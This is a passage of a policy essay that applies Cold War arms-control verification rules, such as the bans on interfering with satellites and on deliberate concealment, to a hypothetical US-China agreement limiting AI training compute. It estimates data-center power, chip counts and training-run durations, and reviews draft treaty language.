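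Several incidents did not destroy a satellite. In 2006 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated an American satellite, apparently without damaging it. In early 2020 a Russian satellite followed an American photographic satellite, at times about 160 kilometers away. This was probably not interference, because following a satellite does not stop it from taking pictures. But a spacecraft that can follow a satellite might also be able to attack it. In 2022 Yuri Borisov, a Russian deputy prime minister, said that Russia's Peresvet laser could blind reconnaissance satellites as high as 1,500 kilometers.

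Jamming of satellite navigation has become common near war zones, but it is a poor example of interference with monitoring. American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which Gleason and Riesbeck think may count as national technical means. The usual jammers drown out the navigation signal at receivers on or near the ground and leave the sensors in orbit working.

CNA's *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) found that the taboo against physically attacking satellites still held. The most serious threat to it may be a weapon that the United States says Russia is developing. CSIS's *A New Era* quotes a 2025 American intelligence report on a new Russian satellite "meant to carry a nuclear weapon as an antisatellite capability". Moscow has denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. A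 nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many countries' satellites at once, including Russia's own.

### Satellites that belong to companies

In 1972 only governments had satellites that could photograph a missile silo. Now companies sell such pictures to governments, newspapers and researchers. The treaties never defined "national technical means", so their text leaves open whether commercial satellites count.

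The best argument for including commercial satellites is that the clause covers the means "at its disposal", which can include equipment a country doesn't own. When the American government orders pictures of a Russian test site from an American company, the company's satellite does the same work as a government satellite. The Outer Space Treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. Gleason and Riesbeck suggest that even commercial communications satellites might qualify if they carry data from test ban monitoring stations.

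The argument is much weaker when the customer is a newspaper or a foreign army. No party to the treaty is then using the satellite to check compliance, so the clause should not protect it. The same satellite could gain and lose protection several times a day, depending on who ordered the pictures. An attacker would rarely know who the customer was, and a government that wanted the satellite protected might have to reveal which pictures it had bought.

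Russia has focused on commercial satellites' military customers. In October 2022, during its war against Ukraine, a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites used in the conflict could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Under the laws of war, a civilian object that contributes effectively to military action can become a lawful target. But that rule governs the countries fighting the war, and does not by itself allow Russia to attack an American company's satellite while Russia and the United States are at peace. According to SpaceNews, Gleason warned two years before the invasion that Russia might interfere with commercial imaging satellites as well as government ones if arms control ended.

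### Was Krepon right?

In November 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, Krepon warned that "treaty trashing" weakened the norms protecting American monitoring satellites. If senators blocked New START, he wrote, the ban on interfering with them would rest on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and on the INF and CFE treaties, which Moscow might leave.

The Senate approved New START the next month, which postponed the outcome he feared by 15 years. That outcome has been broader than he predicted, because the INF and CFE treaties have collapsed too. He was less accurate about who would be responsible. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Russia abandoned the CFE Treaty and suspended New START.

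His claim that lost treaties would weaken the norm is harder to confirm. China had never made the promise when it destroyed a satellite in 2007. Russia followed an American spy satellite in 2020 and carried out its debris-producing test in 2021, but New START was fully in force both times, so the treaty's end cannot explain either act. Russia is not publicly known to have attacked an American monitoring satellite since the treaty expired in February 2026, though less than a year is too short a period to show much.

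Gleason and Riesbeck expected the loss of New START to matter most in a crisis. Military lawyers could no longer cite the treaty to delay an attack on a satellite, and the two governments would have fewer regular contacts in which to clear up misunderstandings. They proposed an agreement that would only ban interference with monitoring satellites. If the Senate would not approve a treaty, the two presidents could sign a nonbinding memorandum and later invite China to join. Morić and Korda would instead include a promise not to interfere in an interim deal that also restored New START's limits and data exchanges.

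## What could be counted in an agreement on AI computing power?

A promise not to interfere with satellites helps a treaty only if the satellites can detect what the treaty limits. In the 1970s they could detect missile launchers, which took months to build in the open, stayed in place, had no civilian use and each fired one missile at a time. An agreement to limit the computing power used for AI would need something to count that has similar properties. Negotiators could choose data-center buildings, the electrical power those buildings can use, the AI chips inside them, the operations the chips perform, or the training runs that produce new models.

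### Buildings and electrical power

A data-center building is the closest equivalent of a silo. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of data-center sites from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its *Colossus 2* describes a faster project in Memphis, Tennessee, where land clearing started in February 2025 and the first chips were apparently running less than eight months later. Even that is long enough for satellites to photograph the site many times.

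Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Large data centers are also few enough to list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts (MW) of power. That is probably an undercount, but even the high end is well below the 2,452 ICBM launchers that SALT II covered.

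Unlike a missile silo, a data center usually has nothing to do with what the agreement would limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity goes to computing other than AI.

Analysts can estimate a site's electrical power from outside because computers turn electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculates:

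IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding power for cooling. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

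The method depends on analysts identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no fans visible from above. Epoch AI calculates that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

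Satellites can sometimes show whether a data center is running. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, China, analysts looked for colored smears that spinning fans leave in a satellite picture, water vapor above the cooling towers, and parked cars. These signs show that the cooling is on, but not what the chips are computing.

### Chips, operations and training runs

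AI chips are much closer to what the parties to an agreement would want to limit. Their makers publish how fast they are, and nobody can train a large model without them. In some ways they are like the mobile missiles of the 1980s, which were hard to find in the field but came from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But satellites can't detect chips indoors, and an owner can move or replace them without changing the building.

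Counting operations would bring an agreement closer still to the computing that produces a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four would limit the operations in a single training run, one to 10²⁴ FLOP, one to 10²⁵ and two to 10²⁷. An operation leaves no trace outside the building except heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest measuring the energy that reaches a data center and estimating the number of operations from it. They warn that such coarse measurements might detect only large violations.

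A training run resembles a missile flight test because it shows a developer whether a new design works, but it is harder to observe from outside. A missile in a flight test crosses hundreds of kilometers of sky and broadcasts telemetry, whereas a training run takes place indoors, on chips that may have been used to answer customers' questions the week before.

| Unit | Visible from outside? | Slow to add or move? | Recognizable purpose? | Few enough to list? | How closely tied to capability? |
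|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closely, until MIRVs |
| Data-center building | Yes, if large | Yes | Partly, from its cooling | Yes, above 10 MW | Loosely |
| Electrical power | Indirectly, from its cooling | Yes | No | Yes, by site | Loosely |
| AI chip | No | No | Yes, but for both training and inference | No, about 20 million, though from few makers | Closely |
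| Operations performed | No | No | No | Only as a total | Closely, but algorithms improve |
| Training run | No | No | Yes, to someone with access | Yes, if large | Most closely |

Nothing that could be counted in an agreement on AI computing power has all the properties that launchers had, and the things a satellite can see are poor measures of AI capability. The visible parts of a data center are the building and its power and cooling equipment, which any large computing business needs, so they don't show whether the computers are used for AI. These parts also last for many years, while each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity, so a data center's computing power can grow while its visible parts stay the same.

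A site's electrical power is only loosely connected to its computing power. Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the leading AI chip of 2023) that would have the same top speed. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, 1,037 MW, but only about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has 1,112,000 with 946 MW. Huawei's site has 81,000 with 170 MW, less than half as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

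### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose an analyst knows only the power of the New Carlisle site and wants to know how quickly it could train a very large model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the site's IT power at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Dividing and multiplying that figure by the factor of 1.4 gives a range of 741 to 1,452 MW.

The number of chips a given amount of power can run depends on their type. The site actually uses Amazon's own chips, but an analyst watching a secretive country might not know that. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s, Nvidia's next generation of chip, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 239 MW, or 2.2 kW per chip. A GB200 is also about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

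The table uses a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (10^26.7), the size of xAI's Grok 4, which *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists as the largest on record. An H100's top speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that most large training runs are thought to use. No run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so the table assumes, for illustration, that the run achieves between 25 and 50 percent of it. The number of days is then 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × top speed × share achieved × 86,400 seconds).

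| | 741 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,452 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the chips are H100s | 617,000 chips | 864,000 chips | 1,210,000 chips |
| Days for the run | 9 to 19 | 7 to 14 | 5 to 10 |
| If the chips are GB200s | 341,000 chips | 477,000 chips | 668,000 chips |
| Days for the run | 7 to 14 | 5 to 10 | 3.5 to 7 |

The estimate ranges from 3.5 to 19 days, a factor of about 5.5. This range comes from uncertainty about power (a factor of 2), the type of chip (1.4), and the share of top speed at which the chips run (2).

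Leaving aside how efficiently the chips work, the site's capacity is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. That is not much worse than the factor of 2.3 that the SALT negotiators accepted for warheads on the Minuteman III, which had three in service and seven on record. If an agreement limited only how much computing a country could do, outside estimates might be about as good as the launcher counts were.

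An agreement that limited training runs would be much harder to check. In a year, New Carlisle could complete between 19 and 105 runs of this size, or none if it spent all its time on inference. Satellite images might show the same buildings and spinning fans in every case. By contrast, the other side had learned a missile's maximum load from watching flight tests, and a silo with one missile could deliver only one load.

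The site would not have to stop its other work either. With a tenth of its chips, the run would take between 35 and 190 days. Measuring the site's electricity use would do little to reveal the run. At the central estimate of the site's power, the run would use roughly 120 to 340 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI says large sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, and at that rate the run would account for about 2 to 6 percent of New Carlisle's electricity use in a year. Even with exact measurements, an observer would still need to know what almost all the other electricity was used for.

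### Changes that leave the building alone

Owners can replace old chips with new ones in the same building. The Soviet Union upgraded its silos in much the same way with the SS-19, but chips improve faster than missiles did. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that the leading sites get about 40 percent more computing from a megawatt each year. Epoch AI projects that Google Omaha will have two-thirds more power in 2028 than in 2026 but four and a half times as much computing capacity. A ceiling on megawatts would therefore become looser every year unless the parties kept lowering it.

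A site's use can also change while its appearance stays the same. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the capacity of an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis. A photograph would not have revealed the contract. Switching chips between training and inference takes no construction either. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to tell the two apart, even with power measurements taken at the site, if a government was trying to disguise them.

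A large training run doesn't need a large site if developers can divide it among several. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data center. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a government that divides a run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They argue that if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 percent, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. They expected distributed training to become practical at large scale, but were unsure how far it would go.

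An agreement with a fixed limit on training compute would permit more capable models every year, even if every party kept to it, because algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, three years from now, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve as much as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today.

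This trend weakens some agreements more than others. A developer with more computing power can use the better algorithms too, so a limit may still hold back the most advanced models. A limit works less well for stopping anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, because more and more small sites become able to reach it. SALT didn't face quite the same problem, because a country still needed launchers to fire its missiles even as they became more accurate.

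### Sites that nobody has declared

Estimating the power of a known site is easier than finding one that a government wants to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, everything fits in a shipping container.

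The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from one researcher's computer program for recognizing data centers in satellite pictures, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites and other methods could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

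Whether such a site matters depends on the limit. The table uses the limits from the four proposals, plus the size of the Grok 4 run. It again assumes that the chips achieve 25 to 50 percent of their top speed.

| Size of training run | Time at a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 to 2 days | 3 to 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 to 23 days | 1 to 2 days |
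| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 to 3.2 years | 2 to 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 to 6 years | 4 to 8 months |

A hidden site near the smallest size that satellites can find would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a weekend. Satellites alone might therefore give enough warning for the loosest of these limits, but not for the strictest. As algorithms improve, governments have a reason to lower the limit, which would make it harder to check.

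Production records are another way to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a very generous one, since a single cluster with that many chips would be comparable to Colossus 2.

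Locating the chips is harder than finding out who bought them. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By December 2026, Epoch AI covered an estimated 46 percent, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. It concentrates on large, recent sites and isn't trying to find every one. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments put permits online, but a government hiding a data center wouldn't release that information.

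### What the studies add from inside

Researchers who have studied verification broadly agree that outside observation is useful but insufficient. Wasil and colleagues discuss ten methods and put five under "national technical means": remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Their category is broader than the one in the arms treaties because it includes anything a government can do without the other side's approval, even if it doesn't involve technical equipment, such as checking customs records or hearing from a disaffected engineer. Wasil and colleagues consider these methods a valuable starting point for detecting large facilities and unusual imports, but weak against violations in software or determined concealment.

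*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a Rand Corporation working paper, gives satellites an even smaller part. It describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. But it lists satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements.

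The inside checks in these studies serve several purposes:

- A register of chips shows how many exist and where they should be. Scher and Thiergart would follow each chip from the factory onward, instead of hoping to find secret data centers. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant did much the same at the factory gate.
- Inspections confirm that the chips in a building match the register, and that nobody has moved or replaced them.
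- Workload checks test whether the chips did what their owner says. One idea, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, is to verify the owner's account of a training run without exposing the model. The owner also has to account for enough of the chips' time to show that too little was left over for a forbidden run.
- Whistleblower programs and interviews may reveal what equipment cannot, such as a hidden site or a false account of a known one.

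Of these checks, interviews and whistleblower programs could start soon, but Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Checks that use chips and monitoring devices could give much stronger evidence, but a determined government could probably get around them until researchers solve several technical problems. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of work, and suggested that giving inspectors more access could often make up for the missing technology.

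AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work alongside employees and can question them would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, and compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without the controllers seeing it. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about and can enter freely, but it does not help with sites nobody has found.

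Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider hidden sites the weakest part of any agreement. At a known site, the parties can always fall back on switching the chips off and checking that they stay off. New chips come from so few factories that the parties could track them from the start. No new chips could then reach a secret site, so the parties would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But chips made before the agreement would remain a problem for as long as they worked. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not cover how the United States and China would satisfy each other that both were running these checks honestly.

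Even a complete count of chips and operations would reveal little about the resulting model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts verifying how a model will behave with telling a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25, which inspectors could do by physical measurement. There is no comparable measurement of what an AI model will do.

### Charging every site its maximum

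An AI agreement could borrow the idea behind SALT II's "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" rule and count every data center as holding the most computing power it plausibly could, so nobody would have to prove what was inside. Analysts would estimate each site's electrical power from outside and multiply it by the performance per watt of the best chips available.

For example, suppose the rule used the rate at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

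| Site | IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents charged | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (US) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,019,000 | None |
| Colossus 2 (US) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,170,000 | 1.05 times |
| New Carlisle (US) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,280,000 | 1.6 times |
| Horinger (China) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 210,000 | 2.6 times |

The rule would disadvantage China most, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. China would be charged for American chips that US export controls were designed to keep from it. Applying the factor of 1.4 for errors in the power estimate would raise every charge further. The rule would also give countries a reason to install the best chips, since they would be charged for them anyway. Charging seven warheads to each Minuteman III would have created a similar incentive to deploy all seven.

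Ordinary data centers would need an exemption. If AI used only a fifth of a country's data-center power, counting all of it would overstate the country's AI computing by a factor of about five, even before allowing for the type of chip. Weak cooling might serve as the visible sign that a building is exempt, as missing bomb-bay doors did for aircraft under SALT II, since a building that can't remove much heat can't run many AI chips at full speed. At Horinger, Epoch AI leaves out one of the three zones because it lacks the cooling AI work would need. But the Amazon buildings without visible fans would be wrongly exempted, and an owner could add cooling later, though satellite images might show the change.

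The parties would also have to decide whether to change the rate at which they count a site's computing as chips improve. If they kept the 2026 rate, sites with newer chips would soon have far more computing than the agreement recorded. If they raised the rate every year, a country that had bought no new chips would use up more of its allowance even though its chips did no more work than before.

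All this would produce a usable count of capacity, but limiting capacity is a poor substitute for limiting training. To prevent a country from completing a run the size of Grok 4's within a year, an agreement would have to hold it to about 16,000 H100-equivalents, assuming again that the chips achieve half their top speed. The limit would have to cover the whole country, since a government could split the run among sites. At Abilene's rate, that capacity would use 13 MW, while the 96 data centers that Epoch AI tracks have 15,100 MW. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten limit speed directly, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Applied to whole sites, even the looser limit would rule out Horinger as it stands, and New Carlisle is about 16 times over it. An honest government would have to close most of its AI industry, including all the inference its citizens and companies use, to prove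 that it was not training a forbidden model.

A less burdensome version would start with the maximum charge and let the owner reduce it by admitting inspectors. The INF Treaty similarly counted SS-20 canisters as full until their owner proved otherwise. China could accept the full charge for a military data center it wanted to keep closed, and let inspectors count the chips at Horinger to lower that site's charge from 210,000 to about 81,000. The inspectors would then have to return or leave monitoring in place, because the owner could install better chips after they left.

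## Would bans on interference and concealment work for computing power?

The 1972 ban on interference would protect a satellite that photographs a data center as well as it protected one that photographed a silo. The ban on concealment would achieve much less. It stopped governments from covering things that satellites could otherwise see, but AI chips have always been kept inside buildings, where satellites can't photograph them.

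Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and copied Article XII of the ABM Treaty into their agreement unchanged.

### The old text at a data center

Each side would check the other with the national technical means "at its disposal". Satellites that photograph cooling towers or measure heat would clearly count, but they would have no equivalent of telemetry to collect. AI chips exchange data through cables inside a building, so an outsider has to tap the cables or break into the network to read that data. Article XII doesn't define technical means, so the two governments could disagree about whether hacking counts.

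Each side would also have to act "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". International lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying is legal, but both countries' national laws make it a crime to break into a company's network or bribe an employee for its shipping records. The SALT negotiators never agreed where permissible national means ended and espionage began, but they could leave the question open because satellites did most of the monitoring. With AI, the methods closest to espionage would also be the most revealing. For example, Wasil and colleagues count customs data among national technical means. American officials can lawfully study records of American exports, but they would probably need a spy to see a Chinese chip distributor's records.

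The promise not to interfere was easy to keep at a missile base, because running a base does not normally disrupt satellite photography. Routine work on a computer network, however, regularly disrupts spying from inside it. An engineer who installs a security update may unknowingly lock out a foreign intelligence agency. If the clause protected network access, that update could be a breach, and no company would leave its systems open to every attacker so that one government could keep its access. A clause that did not protect network access would cover only what an observer can learn from outside the building.

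The ban on deliberate concealment exempts current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices. Building an ordinary roof is such a practice, so the old text would allow it, and other countries would learn little about what is under it. The table applies the ban and its exemption to five things an operator might do.

| What the operator does | What the other side loses | Breach of the 1972 text? |
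|---|---|---|
| Installs faster chips under an existing roof | Any sign that the site can do more computing | No |
| Puts a screen around rooftop fans that used to be in the open | The fan count, and so the estimate of electrical power | Probably, if such screens were not normal before |
| Builds a new site cooled by river water, without fans | The same estimate | Probably not, unless the purpose was to hide |
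| Encrypts the traffic between two sites | Evidence that the sites are sharing a training run | Arguable |
| Runs useless calculations to keep power use steady | Changes in power use that might reveal a run | Yes, if the other side can prove the motive |

A ban would help most against screens that hide cooling equipment. Data centers have drawn complaints about noise, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes, so an operator could plausibly describe a screen as a noise barrier. SALT II's rule on silo shelters applied whatever the reason for the shelter, and a similar rule would work for cooling equipment.

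Encryption could arguably breach a ban on concealment, because the exception covers only building and refitting. A company encrypts its traffic deliberately, so under the 1972 wording the other side could call this a breach. Under the 1979 definition, the other side would have to show that the company meant to hinder verification, and the company could answer that it was keeping out criminals. Soviet encryption of telemetry was suspicious because the Soviets had previously sent it unencrypted. Data centers normally encrypt their traffic, so encryption there would not raise the same suspicion.

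START I settled the telemetry dispute by banning nearly all encryption of missile test data and requiring each side to hand over its tapes of that data. The ban was workable because there were few test flights and only the missile's engineers needed the data. No government would ban encryption in data centers, which handle bank payments, medical records and state secrets. The duty to hand over data is more promising. For AI, it would mean giving the other side records of how the chips had been used.

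### A draft agreement that reuses the clause

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, has already put the 1972 wording into a draft AI agreement. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a commentary on each article. The team wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that a government that recognized this danger might attack a rival's AI projects, and offers the agreement as an alternative.

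The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. In Article X, each party "undertakes not to interfere" with the others' national technical means and promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The team says it borrowed the language from the ABM Treaty, but there are four differences:

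- The draft defines national technical means, which the 1972 text did not. They include "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities".
- It has no exception for current practices.
- Its dispute procedure covers "ambiguous situations" but has no separate heading for unintended interference.
- It encourages parties to watch countries that have not joined.

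The word "cyber" raises the problem of the security update, and another article makes it worse. That article allows parties, as a last resort, to take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. A company that finds foreign code in its network cannot easily tell whether the code is there to observe or to destroy, and few governments would leave it in place while they asked. Spy satellites did not raise this problem because they could not harm the silos they photographed.

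Without the exception for current practices, somebody could call an ordinary roof deliberate concealment. The team almost certainly did not intend this. Its draft puts monitors inside declared clusters, so the ban on concealment matters mostly for undeclared ones. Still, a sentence exempting normal buildings would prevent the dispute.

Satellites could not enforce the draft's limits anyway. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, while the smallest data centers that satellites can reliably find need about 10 megawatts, more than 500 times as much. The low threshold still makes sense, because 64 to 128 of these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year and would fit in a shipping container. Sixteen would need four to eight years. These estimates use the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second per chip and assume the chips achieve 25 to 50 percent of it.

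The MIRI team accepts that national technical means would not be enough, so its draft adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, a council of 15 countries approved inspections by majority vote. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. That may be the only arrangement the two would sign, and a refusal would at least be informative, as Morić and Korda argue about nuclear inspections.

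In the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What a new clause would have to name

The 1972 text worked without definitions because the two governments roughly knew what it covered. An AI version would need to be more specific in at least four places.

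A ban on interference would have to name the means it protects. A workable list would include satellites and any other equipment that observes from outside the other country's territory without sending anything into its networks. It should also cover commercial satellites while they take pictures for a party to the agreement. The list should leave out network access. Both countries would go on hacking each other, as they would without an agreement, but blocking those attempts would not violate the ban.

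The clause would also have to specify what must not be concealed: the parts of a data center that are useful to observe by satellite, such as cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The ban should apply whatever the motive, and an owner who needs a new cover should have to announce it first. The clause should state that roofs and encryption are allowed, to prevent long disputes about them.

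A ban would have to bind companies as well as governments. In 1972 the two governments owned every silo, so a promise by "each Party" covered them all. Most large AI data centers belong to companies, and an American company that covered its cooling fans would not obviously put the United States in breach. Each government would have to pass laws requiring companies to register their chips, keep tamper-evident records of their use and leave the listed equipment uncovered. The MIRI draft would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation.

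Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a model trained for the army might escape them. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators continuing access to laboratories during training, but no regulation requires it.

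Laws like these would show each government what its own companies were doing, which is different from convincing the other government. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI for often blurring this distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons, whereas arms control treaties let rival governments check each other. National technical means are a way for rivals to check each other, but most proposals for monitoring chips resemble the agency's checks.

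Finally, the parties would need a body like the Standing Consultative Commission, but much faster. Some questions about Soviet compliance took years to resolve. Under the MIRI draft, a party has 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. Even that would be too slow to stop a training run at the draft's limit. At the chip speeds assumed above, 100,000 H100s would finish such a run in about 6 to 11 hours. The commission could still establish afterward what had happened, and the parties could agree in advance to pause a suspicious cluster while they talked.

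### Two superpowers, then and now

In 1972 both superpowers had satellites, their forces were roughly equal, and new weapons took years to build. Only the first of these conditions clearly holds for the United States and China in late 2026.

China and the United States both have spy satellites, but the United States depends on them more, because China can learn a great deal about American sites from public announcements and permits. Soviet secrecy created a similar imbalance in the 1960s, and Moscow still agreed to Article XII, partly to protect its own satellites. China has the same reason to agree to a ban on interference.

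The biggest difference from the Cold War is the lack of parity. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was ahead in missile launchers and the United States in MIRVs, so each could accept a freeze because its own lead offset the other's. In AI computing, the United States leads in nearly everything an agreement would count. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending export restrictions, so he had an interest in the claim, but few people dispute the American lead in hardware. A freeze would keep China in second place, and an equal ceiling would require the United States to give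 up far more than China.

The United States is also trying to widen the gap. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Four days later President Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", according to KJZZ. These restrictions may make an agreement harder to check as well as harder to reach. American officials can trace chips that American companies sell, but American export records don't cover chips made in China, and Bessent thinks China is ordering few American chips because it is building its own.

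AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The Interim Agreement lasted five years, perhaps half the time a government needed to take a new type of missile from research to deployment. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient every year, then after five years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that today needs 243 times as much computing (3⁵), about half as much as the largest training run on record used. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes to prevent this by banning research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Checking compliance with that ban would require tracking researchers as well as machines, which no SALT agreement attempted.

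The 1972 agreements needed only two governments, but an agreement on AI computing would also depend on the countries that make the chips or host data centers. Those countries are under pressure to choose sides. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the United States drafted a letter telling 35 partners that they could not belong to both its AI and supply-chain group and a rival Chinese organization with 29 founding members. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both.

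### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. They held their first official meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

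On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

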